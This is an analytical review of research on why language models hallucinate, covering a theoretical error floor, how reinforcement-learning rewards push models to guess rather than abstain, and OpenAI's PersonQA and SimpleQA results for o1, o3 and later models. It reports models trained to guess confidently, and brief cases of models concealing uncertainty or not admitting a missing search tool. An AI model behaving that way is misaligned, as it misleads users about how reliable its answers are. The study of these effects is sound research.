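Li and Ng offer two further reasons why such rewards might increase hallucination. The first is that when correct answers are rare, most attempts teach the model nothing and a few have a large effect, which makes training unstable. The second is that a model has to keep its answers varied to find the correct ones, which leads to more hallucinations. This second reason is doubtful, because a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied.

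### A floor set by facts seen once

Models also guess before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model must produce false statements at some minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof connects writing statements to the simpler task of classifying them as valid or false.

Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the much larger number of plausible false ones. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random false ones. The language model can take this test if we count a statement as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. It can make two kinds of mistake:

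- It accepts a share f of the false statements. There are f × |E| of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them at least a share f of the time.
- It rejects a share m of the valid statements. If the model is calibrated, meaning that rejected statements are as common in its own output as in the training text, they make up a share m of what it writes. Valid statements can fill only a tiny part of that share, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

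Together, false statements make up at least about f + m of the model's output. Since half of the test items are of each kind, its error rate on the test is (f + m)/2. The full result is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

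A model with no information about a person's birthday can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. It classifies dates as true or false no better than chance, with an error rate of 50%. Its minimum error rate when writing a date is about twice that, so close to 100%.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity. As the supplement to the *Nature* paper explains, the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a text are of birthdays mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will probably be of birthdays that the text doesn't contain.

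For N training examples, of which a share s are the only example of their question, the bound on the error rate is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays with s = 20%, N = 100 million and a perfectly calibrated model, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18%. With only a million examples the minimum is about 8%, because the third term grows to almost 12 points.

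This is a lower limit on the wrong-answer share (H). It applies when the facts follow no pattern, the text can state each fact in only one way, and each question comes up as often in use as in training. It therefore doesn't predict scores on benchmarks like SimpleQA, whose makers chose hard questions.

### Why size doesn't remove the floor, but abstaining does

The bound holds for any method of turning N examples into a model, so the number of parameters doesn't appear in it. A larger model can memorise more of the facts in its training text, including those stated only once, but not facts missing from that text.

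Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that nearly reaches the floor on hallucination by memorising everything in the training text. Real models are probably well above that floor because they usually need many exposures to learn a fact. Larger models can close some of the gap. More training text could lower the floor itself, but new documents also contain new facts that appear only once.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so it avoids the minimum error rate. It isn't calibrated in the sense used in the proof, because its output contains none of the many answers in the training text. But an assistant doesn't have to match the training text after post-training. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore argue that hallucination is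 inevitable only in base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

Adding more abstentions to the training text wouldn't be enough to fix base models, because the bound also covers text that contains abstentions. A likely reason is that people who write "I don't know" are describing gaps in their own knowledge, so the model learns little about which facts it lacks.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that the earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted a statement as a fact if it belonged to the distribution of documents, whether or not it was true. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even something true. The 2025 paper instead separates valid statements from errors. It adds that its bound also covers hallucinations defined as statements unsupported by the training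 data, because it assumes that those data contain no errors.

The paper acknowledges other simplifications. The theory treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out vague or hedged answers. It also treats a long biography with one false detail the same as one with twenty.

The argument has a larger gap between its two halves, because the bound is a theorem about pretraining, while the claim that benchmarks lead models to keep guessing after post-training is about how developers behave. The expected-reward calculation makes that claim plausible but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Measuring it requires comparing models that were trained differently.

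### What reasoning training did to existing models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with versions that had not had reasoning training. It grouped the reasoning models by training method. Some had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) and then had reinforcement learning. Others had only reinforcement learning, or only fine-tuning on the output of a stronger reasoning model (distillation). The table gives accuracy before and after reasoning training for nine of the twelve pairs.

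| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
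| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full process generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. But they measured only accuracy (A), so we can't tell from the results what happened to g.

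The pairs also differ in more than their training stages, because different companies and research groups made them. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with the finished assistant DeepSeek-V3 because the base model that R1 started from was too expensive to run. The Qwen3-32B pair, one of the three left out of the table, compares the same model with thinking on and off.

Training on mathematics probably didn't erase two thirds of what MiMo knew about trivia. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the damage to models repeating the same flawed idea in different words or giving a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. In models with only one training stage, the probabilities of answers also corresponded poorly to whether the answers were right, and a simple classifier reading the models' internal activations was worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Losing this information about their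 own uncertainty would make it harder for models to abstain sensibly.

Li and Ng report the opposite result for DeepSeek-R1. They compared six reasoning models with models without reasoning training, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on three benchmarks. One pair was R1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

The benchmarks probably explain why the two studies' results differ. Yao and colleagues asked for facts from memory, whereas Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval, none of which isolates rare facts. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Li and Ng scored HalluQA in a similar way. In HaluEval, a model must choose the correct answer from two, so the test can't measure willingness to abstain. When Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, they traced most of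 the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning.

Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models received their reasoning training only through distillation, so their results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The two papers mostly agree about these models.

A survey by Hu and colleagues overstates the disagreement by presenting it as an open debate about whether full training increases hallucination. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) understates it by citing both papers as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, although all four of Yao and colleagues' fully trained models became more accurate.

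### Training away the ability to refuse

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the incentive more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with a reward of 1 or 0 and counted their refusals. The training set was about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and the models were told to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Every problem had an answer, so a refusal always received a reward of 0.

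All four models became much less willing to refuse. Afterwards, they refused at most 2% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems and at most 16% of SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, and rewarded the models for refusing to answer those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these problems by altering real ones. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers and gives the average of the rest, but the altered problem omits the list's starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed a length for the list and answered 37, while the same model trained with the unanswerable problems included replied "I don't know".

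| Model | Refusals on SelfAware: ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics): ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Refusing was easy to restore in the three larger models. Accuracy fell by a few points on most mathematics tests, and by 3 to 10 points on a set of only 40 problems from one 2023 competition.

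This is only indirect evidence about rare facts. Nobody could say where all aliens are, so to refuse that question a model has to detect a problem with the question itself. Somebody does know when an obscure scientist was born, so to refuse that question a model has to detect that it lacks the answer. The new training rewarded only the first kind of refusal. If a problem was answerable but too hard for the model, guessing still gave it a better chance of reward than abstaining.

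The answerable tests were also all in mathematics, so these results don't show whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also refuse many answerable ones.

### Deducting a point for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the penalty on answerable factual questions. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on questions from the CRAG benchmark. One version of each model received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. GRPO compares each reward with the average and rescales it, so these rewards are equivalent to 1 and 0. The other version received +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

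These are the average results on four sets of closed-book questions, with guess rates calculated from them:

| Model | Training reward | Accuracy, A | Wrong-answer share, H | Guess rate, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (original model) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 79% |
| | Abstaining as bad as a wrong answer | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99% |
| | Abstaining better than a wrong answer | 18.6% | 12.9% | 16% |
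| Llama 3.1 8B | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 78% |
| | Abstaining as bad as a wrong answer | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% |
| | Abstaining better than a wrong answer | 31.0% | 20.5% | 30% |

The first reward raised both A and H because the models stopped abstaining. For Llama, abstentions fell by about 15 points, while correct answers rose by about 5 and wrong answers by about 10. So the original model had abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly, but most of the new answers were wrong.

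The second reward greatly reduced g in both models, but it also reduced correct answers. Compared with the original models, accuracy fell by 1 point for Llama and 4 for Qwen, which was almost a fifth of Qwen's correct answers. Compared with the first reward, accuracy was 6 points lower for Llama and 10 lower for Qwen, but the share of wrong answers was also lower, by 43 and 58 points. For both models, the second version is therefore better than the first if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

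Supervised fine-tuning can also teach abstention, but here it was less selective. Using a method called R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed its target answer to "I don't know" if none was correct. Fine-tuning on these targets cut Qwen's guess rate to about 13%, but also lowered its accuracy from 22.7% to 9.8%.

None of the four question sets consists only of rare facts. The closest is a set of hard CRAG questions that almost none of the trained models answered correctly, this time with search results in the prompt. The Llama version that lost points only for wrong answers abstained on 84.5% of these questions and answered the other 15.5% wrong. The version for which abstaining was scored the same as a wrong answer got nearly all of them wrong. This supports the idea that models that learn to guess on questions they sometimes get right also guess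 on questions they almost never get right.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again with search results. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct, p, is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
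| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the theory predicts, Llama abstained more when the threshold was higher. The researchers consider 0 the best reward for abstaining, but they judge it by A − H, which itself has a threshold of 50%. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, a reward of +0.5 scores highest, with 3 points per 100 questions compared with −2 and −23 for the other settings. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

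### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also keep answering but state how sure it is, so the user can decide how much confidence to require. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earned −q².

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then

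p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving its most probable answer. It gains nothing by deliberately giving a bad answer and accurately predicting that it will be wrong. Guessing a birthday with a stated confidence of 1/365 loses no points on average, but stating 90% confidence loses about 0.8 points on average.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the usual 1 or 0. They trained the models on questions with ten paragraphs of text, sometimes removing the relevant paragraphs. On new questions of this kind, accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the confidence reward and 63.0% without it. The confidence reward reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3.

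On six other benchmarks, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 points for the base model, 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21 with the confidence reward. Average accuracy after ordinary training was 53.9%, so a model that reported nearly 100% confidence in every answer would have a gap of about 46 points. Accuracy was slightly higher with the confidence reward, at 56.2%.

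So A did not fall, but g can't be calculated because the models always answered. To reduce wrong answers, a user would have to discard those with low stated confidence, which would work only moderately well. On these six benchmarks, a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

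In their training on these questions, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also points out that exact matching rejects some valid answers. Such a reward trains the model to lower its confidence in those answers or stop giving them.

### What is known about the largest models

All the experiments that changed the reward used models with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that a reward of 1 or 0 can nearly eliminate abstention and that a different reward can restore it, but both effects could be larger or smaller in a model a hundred times bigger, whose developers combine many kinds of training.

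Developers don't necessarily use a plain reward of 1 or 0 for factual questions. According to the *Nature* paper, OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. That would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning for reasoning always made models guess more.

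Li found large differences in guess rate between developers, which also suggests that training choices matter, but we can't tell which ones without knowing the rewards.

The *Nature* paper includes an experiment on large models, but it changed how they answered, not how they were trained. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

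The method reduced wrong answers without adding facts or training, so these models already had some usable information about which of their answers were unreliable. They had not fully used it when they answered only once.

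## Why o3 gave more wrong answers about people than o1

On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, although it also gave more correct ones. o1 declined to answer more than a third of the questions, while o3 declined about one in twelve. If o3 had guessed as rarely as o1, it would have given fewer wrong answers than o1. Both are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning training increases hallucination.

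### What OpenAI has disclosed

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes PersonQA in one sentence, without sample questions, marking rules or the number of questions. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the card the week it came out, could find no further details. The version he quotes had only PersonQA results, and OpenAI added SimpleQA results later.

The description also leaves out whether the models could search the web. A model with a search engine should find most publicly available facts, so scores between 36% and 59% suggest that the models answered from memory.

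The first two columns of figures below come from the card. The last two follow from them if the hallucination rate is a share of all questions (H).

| Test | Model | Accuracy, A | Hallucination rate, H | Abstained | Guess rate, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
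| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

OpenAI doesn't say clearly whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones. It says both tests measure "accuracy on attempted answers", which might mean that the rate is a share of attempts. In that case, 84% of o1's attempts were correct, so its 47 correct answers per 100 questions came from 56 attempts, 9 of them wrong. By the same calculation, o3 made 88 attempts and got 29 wrong. The guess rates would then be 17% for o1 and 71% for o3, an even larger increase.

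The published hallucination rates are unlikely to be guess rates. On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%, and o4-mini's add up to 99%. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or of attempts, we would expect these sums from models that almost never abstain, but if it is a guess rate, they would be a strange coincidence.

We can't calculate a margin of error without knowing how many questions PersonQA has. But even if it had only 100, two equally error-prone models would differ by at least 17 points less than 1% of the time.

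### How much of the increase came from guessing

o3 failed to answer 41% of the PersonQA questions correctly. If it had guessed on 30% of those, as o1 did, its wrong-answer share would have been 0.41 × 0.30 = 12%, below o1's 16%. Conversely, if o1 had guessed as readily as o3, it would have given wrong answers to 0.53 × 0.80 = 42% of the questions, well above o3's 33%. The higher guess rate therefore accounts for more than the whole increase, and o3's higher accuracy offset part of it.

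Per 100 questions, o3 abstained 29 fewer times than o1, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7. If the penalty is a full point, o1 scores 31 per 100 questions and o3 scores 26.

OpenAI says o3 gave more wrong answers because it "tends to make more claims overall", which produces both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This matches the figures but mostly restates them, since it does not explain why o3 makes more claims. OpenAI says finding the cause will take more research.

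OpenAI does explain o4-mini's result, saying that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. This explains the difference from o3 well, because o4-mini guessed slightly less readily than o3, so all of its extra wrong answers came from knowing less. It explains little of the difference from o1. If o4-mini had guessed at o1's rate, it would have answered 19% of the questions wrong, only 3 points more than o1, but it actually answered 48% wrong.

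(The exact split depends on which quantity one changes first. Giving o1 the guess rate of o4-mini, then lowering its accuracy, attributes 8 of the 32 extra points to lower accuracy instead of 3. Guessing is the larger part either way.)

The proportions are reversed on SimpleQA, where o4-mini's rate of wrong answers was 35 percentage points higher than o1's. o4-mini's lower accuracy accounts for 22 to 27 of those points.

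### Why SimpleQA barely changed

OpenAI calls the effect on SimpleQA minor, since o3's wrong-answer share was only 7 points higher than o1's. But o1 had abstained on only 9% of those questions, which left few abstentions that o3 could turn into wrong answers. With o3, abstentions nearly disappeared on SimpleQA and fell by about four fifths on PersonQA, so its shift toward answering was at least as strong on SimpleQA.

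As on PersonQA, o3 would have done slightly better than o1 on SimpleQA if it had guessed only as often as o1 did. It would have answered 42% of the questions wrong, compared with o1's 44%.

o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly on both tests but abstained four times as often on PersonQA. It was evidently more cautious about people, or better at recognising which facts about people it lacked. A model that had lost this caution would show the largest increase in wrong answers on PersonQA, as o3 did.

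### Two sets of figures for o1

The increase also depends on the version of o1. OpenAI (2024) reported 55% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate on PersonQA in the o1 system card, but 47% and 16% in a card four months later. In the later card, OpenAI notes that its figures for live models come from their latest versions and can differ from those at launch.

Compared with o1 at launch, o3's share of wrong answers was 1.65 times as high instead of double, and its accuracy was 4 points higher instead of 12. The guess rate still rose from 44% to 80%.

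o1 declined to answer 25% of the questions in the earlier card and 37% in the later one, while its correct answers fell by 8 points and its wrong answers by 4. Updates to a model seldom erase that many facts, so the later version was probably declining questions it could have answered. If so, much of o3's apparent gain in knowledge over o1 came from answering questions the later o1 declined. o3's accuracy on SimpleQA was only 2 points higher than o1's, which also suggests that the two models knew about the same amount.

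### The step from GPT-4o to o1

Comparing a reasoning model with an earlier model that had no reasoning training is more relevant to whether such training increases hallucination. OpenAI's system card for o1 includes two such comparisons, o1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini with GPT-4o-mini. The table also includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model at the time and which answers without first writing a chain of thought. The GPT-4.5 figures come from its system card (OpenAI, 2025) and OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5*.

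| Model | PersonQA: A | H | g | SimpleQA: A | H | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 60% | 38% | 61% | 98% |
| o1, at launch | 55% | 20% | 44% | 47% | 44% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 52% | 72% | 9% | 90% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 20% | 27% | 34% | 7% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 86% | 62.5% | 37.1% | 99% |

The reasoning models o1 and o1-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on both tests than their counterparts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On PersonQA, o1's wrong-answer share was 10 points lower than GPT-4o's. If o1 had kept GPT-4o's guess rate, its higher accuracy would have lowered the share by only 3 points, so most of the drop came from guessing less. o1-mini got fewer questions right than GPT-4o-mini but gave about half as many wrong answers about people.

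These comparisons aren't controlled experiments, because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about pretraining to tell whether the models in each pair share a base model. But they do show that reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't always make a model guess more. OpenAI's first reasoning models guessed less than their predecessors, and the increase came only with a later generation.

GPT-4.5 and o1 at launch gave wrong answers to almost the same share of PersonQA questions, 19% and 20%. GPT-4.5 answered far more questions correctly and guessed on nearly all the rest, while o1 answered fewer correctly and often abstained. o3 answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4.5 and guessed on almost as large a share of the rest, so it gave more wrong answers than either model.

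The GPT-4.5 card lists GPT-4o with an accuracy of 28% and a hallucination rate of 52% on PersonQA. The o1 card lists the same figures for GPT-4o-mini, so the column in the GPT-4.5 card is probably mislabelled. The share of wrong answers was 3 points higher for o3 than for GPT-4o, but the figures in the GPT-4.5 card would suggest that o3 hallucinated much less.

### Four possible causes

OpenAI may have trained o3 with rewards that favoured guessing over abstaining. Small models trained with such rewards showed the same pattern as o3, giving more correct answers but adding even more wrong ones. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and o1 guessed less than GPT-4o, so the amount of reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. Either the rewards must have differed, or something else in the training must have kept o1 from guessing as much. OpenAI hasn't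 published the rewards for either model.

o3 and o4-mini were trained to search the web during their chain of thought, but were tested without search. A model that has learned to look up obscure facts has less need to learn when to abstain, so it may guess when it can't search.

OpenAI later tested whether models admit that they couldn't search. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers gave models tasks that would normally require search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This failure is related to guessing but isn't the same.

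The small model o3-mini provides some evidence against this explanation. It came out before o3 and o4-mini combined reasoning with a full set of tools, yet it got 15% of SimpleQA questions right and 80.3% wrong, a guess rate of 94%. But the technology site TechSpot lists o3-mini among the models that hallucinated less than o3, so tools could still be part of the explanation for questions about people.

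If o3 started from a base model with more factual knowledge, that alone would raise its accuracy and lower its share of wrong answers. A new base model could explain the result only if it was also worse at recognising gaps in its knowledge, or if later training made it less likely to abstain. Unless OpenAI changed the test, the two versions of o1 show that the guess rate can change a lot without a new base model, since o1's moved by 14 points after launch.

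Some of o1's abstentions on PersonQA may have been refusals to discuss private individuals, and OpenAI might have relaxed this policy for o3. OpenAI's refusal tests show no such change. o3 safely handled 100% of requests for highly sensitive personal data, compared with 96% for o1, and complied with 84% of harmless requests, compared with 86% for o1. But these tests cover sensitive data and other disallowed content, so OpenAI could still have changed how o3 handles harmless questions about people.

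The most likely cause seems to be a difference in training that made o3 more willing to answer, because that would explain why o3 abstained less often than o1 on both tests without assuming a large difference in knowledge. The published figures don't show whether that difference lay in the rewards, the tools or the examples of good answers. Giving both models the same questions with and without search would test the explanation based on tools.

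### How the press read the result

Many news reports presented the PersonQA result as a general trend. TechSpot called it a reversal of the steady improvement in earlier models. ComSoc Techblog's summary of a *New York Times* article, in *Sources* (2025), says that errors are rising with new reasoning systems. The OECD's AI incident monitor classified the news as an "AI hazard" in *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025).

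The figures don't support such a broad conclusion. On SimpleQA, o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, 51% compared with 61%, and o1 gave fewer than GPT-4o on both tests. Willison found the increase from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. The reports were right that o3 made more false statements about people than o1, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers. But o3 also made more true statements, and most readers of the reports would not have learned that.

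### What OpenAI has measured since

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI reported errors in realistic conversations with web browsing switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces GPT-5 as a system that combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compared both with older models on prompts from ChatGPT traffic:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
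|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 made the most correct claims per response, which fits OpenAI's earlier remark that it makes more claims overall. Combining the first and last columns gives about 1.1 incorrect claims per response for o3 and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking. The newer reasoning model thus made almost as many correct claims as o3 with less than a third of the incorrect ones, and it did better than the fast model released alongside it. In this setting, the reversal lasted for only one generation.

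But these figures are shares of claims, comparable to the error rate among attempts, so we can't calculate g from them. With browsing on, they measure how well a model finds and reads sources as much as what it remembers.

Some evidence comes from smaller models tested without browsing. Republic World (2025) reports that o4-mini had an error rate of 75% in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison. GPT-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate, at 22%, but made far fewer errors, so it must have abstained much more often.

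The improvement after GPT-5 was uneven. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 lists incorrect claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The test had evidently changed, because the rate for GPT-5's reasoning model had been 4.5% a few months earlier, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Figures from different cards therefore can't be treated as one trend.

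In 2026 OpenAI's system cards moved further away from tests like PersonQA. The hallucination section of the July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

Testing on earlier models' mistakes favours a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. On the questions the old model got wrong, the new one would get only 10% wrong and look ten times better, although the two are equally reliable. The distortion is smaller in practice because real models share many errors and users flag only some of them. OpenAI warns that the flagged conversations aren't representative.

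The same card describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the last replies in past ChatGPT conversations. It concealed uncertainty roughly 10% less often than GPT-5.5. Some problems increased, apparently including fabricated facts, but OpenAI says such problems are very rare and that the model judging them is imprecise.

An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), uses a broader test with three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, errors flagged by users, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the claims. The new version of Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three sets than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT default. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test whether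 the tested models could also search the web.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the card again covers only conversations that users flagged. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvements were particularly large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning can't be the main source of those gains.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra also gave a single hallucination rate for each model, and these figures changed twice within about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports from archived copies that the rates were first 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, and then 4.2% and 12.2% again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's each time, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel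 and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

The hallucination sections for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't include PersonQA or SimpleQA results, so they can't show whether newer models guess less than o3 about people when they answer from memory. Making fewer errors in ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee that a model will guess less. GPT-5.5 came out after several rounds of such improvements and still guessed far more often than it abstained on Li's rarest tier.

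## Results across model releases on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Newer models answer many more hard factual questions from memory than 2024 models did. On AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy (A) rose from 39% to 67% in under a year. The guess rate (g) has followed no such trend. In autumn 2026 the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions it didn't get right. The figure was 4% for one version of Google's Gemini 4.

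### How OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions

Wei and colleagues had human annotators write the questions. They saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second annotator then independently answered each remaining question, which stayed only if the two annotators agreed. A third annotator answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions. Wei and colleagues estimate from the mismatches that about 3% of SimpleQA is ambiguous or has a faulty reference answer.

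SimpleQA contains some questions that GPT-4 usually answered correctly, because its filter required only one wrong answer in four tries. A model that is right 90% of the time will make at least one mistake in four independent tries about a third of the time.

The filter also favours questions on which OpenAI's models tend to guess. If all four answers were "I don't know", none was wrong, and the annotator had to write a new question. SimpleQA therefore probably overstates how prone OpenAI's models of that period were to guessing, relative to other developers' models.

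Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored nearly all of them, so a low SimpleQA score may often reflect a failure to recall stored facts.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

In 2025, researchers at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and published the result as *SimpleQA Verified*. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a third of its answers were dates. The researchers kept only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also dropped questions whose source websites restrict how AI developers use their text. Where they had a choice, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrong.

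They then compared sources and removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the answers were unclear or the sources conflicted. That is 12%, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Selecting hard questions probably raised the share of faulty ones, because even correct answers are marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

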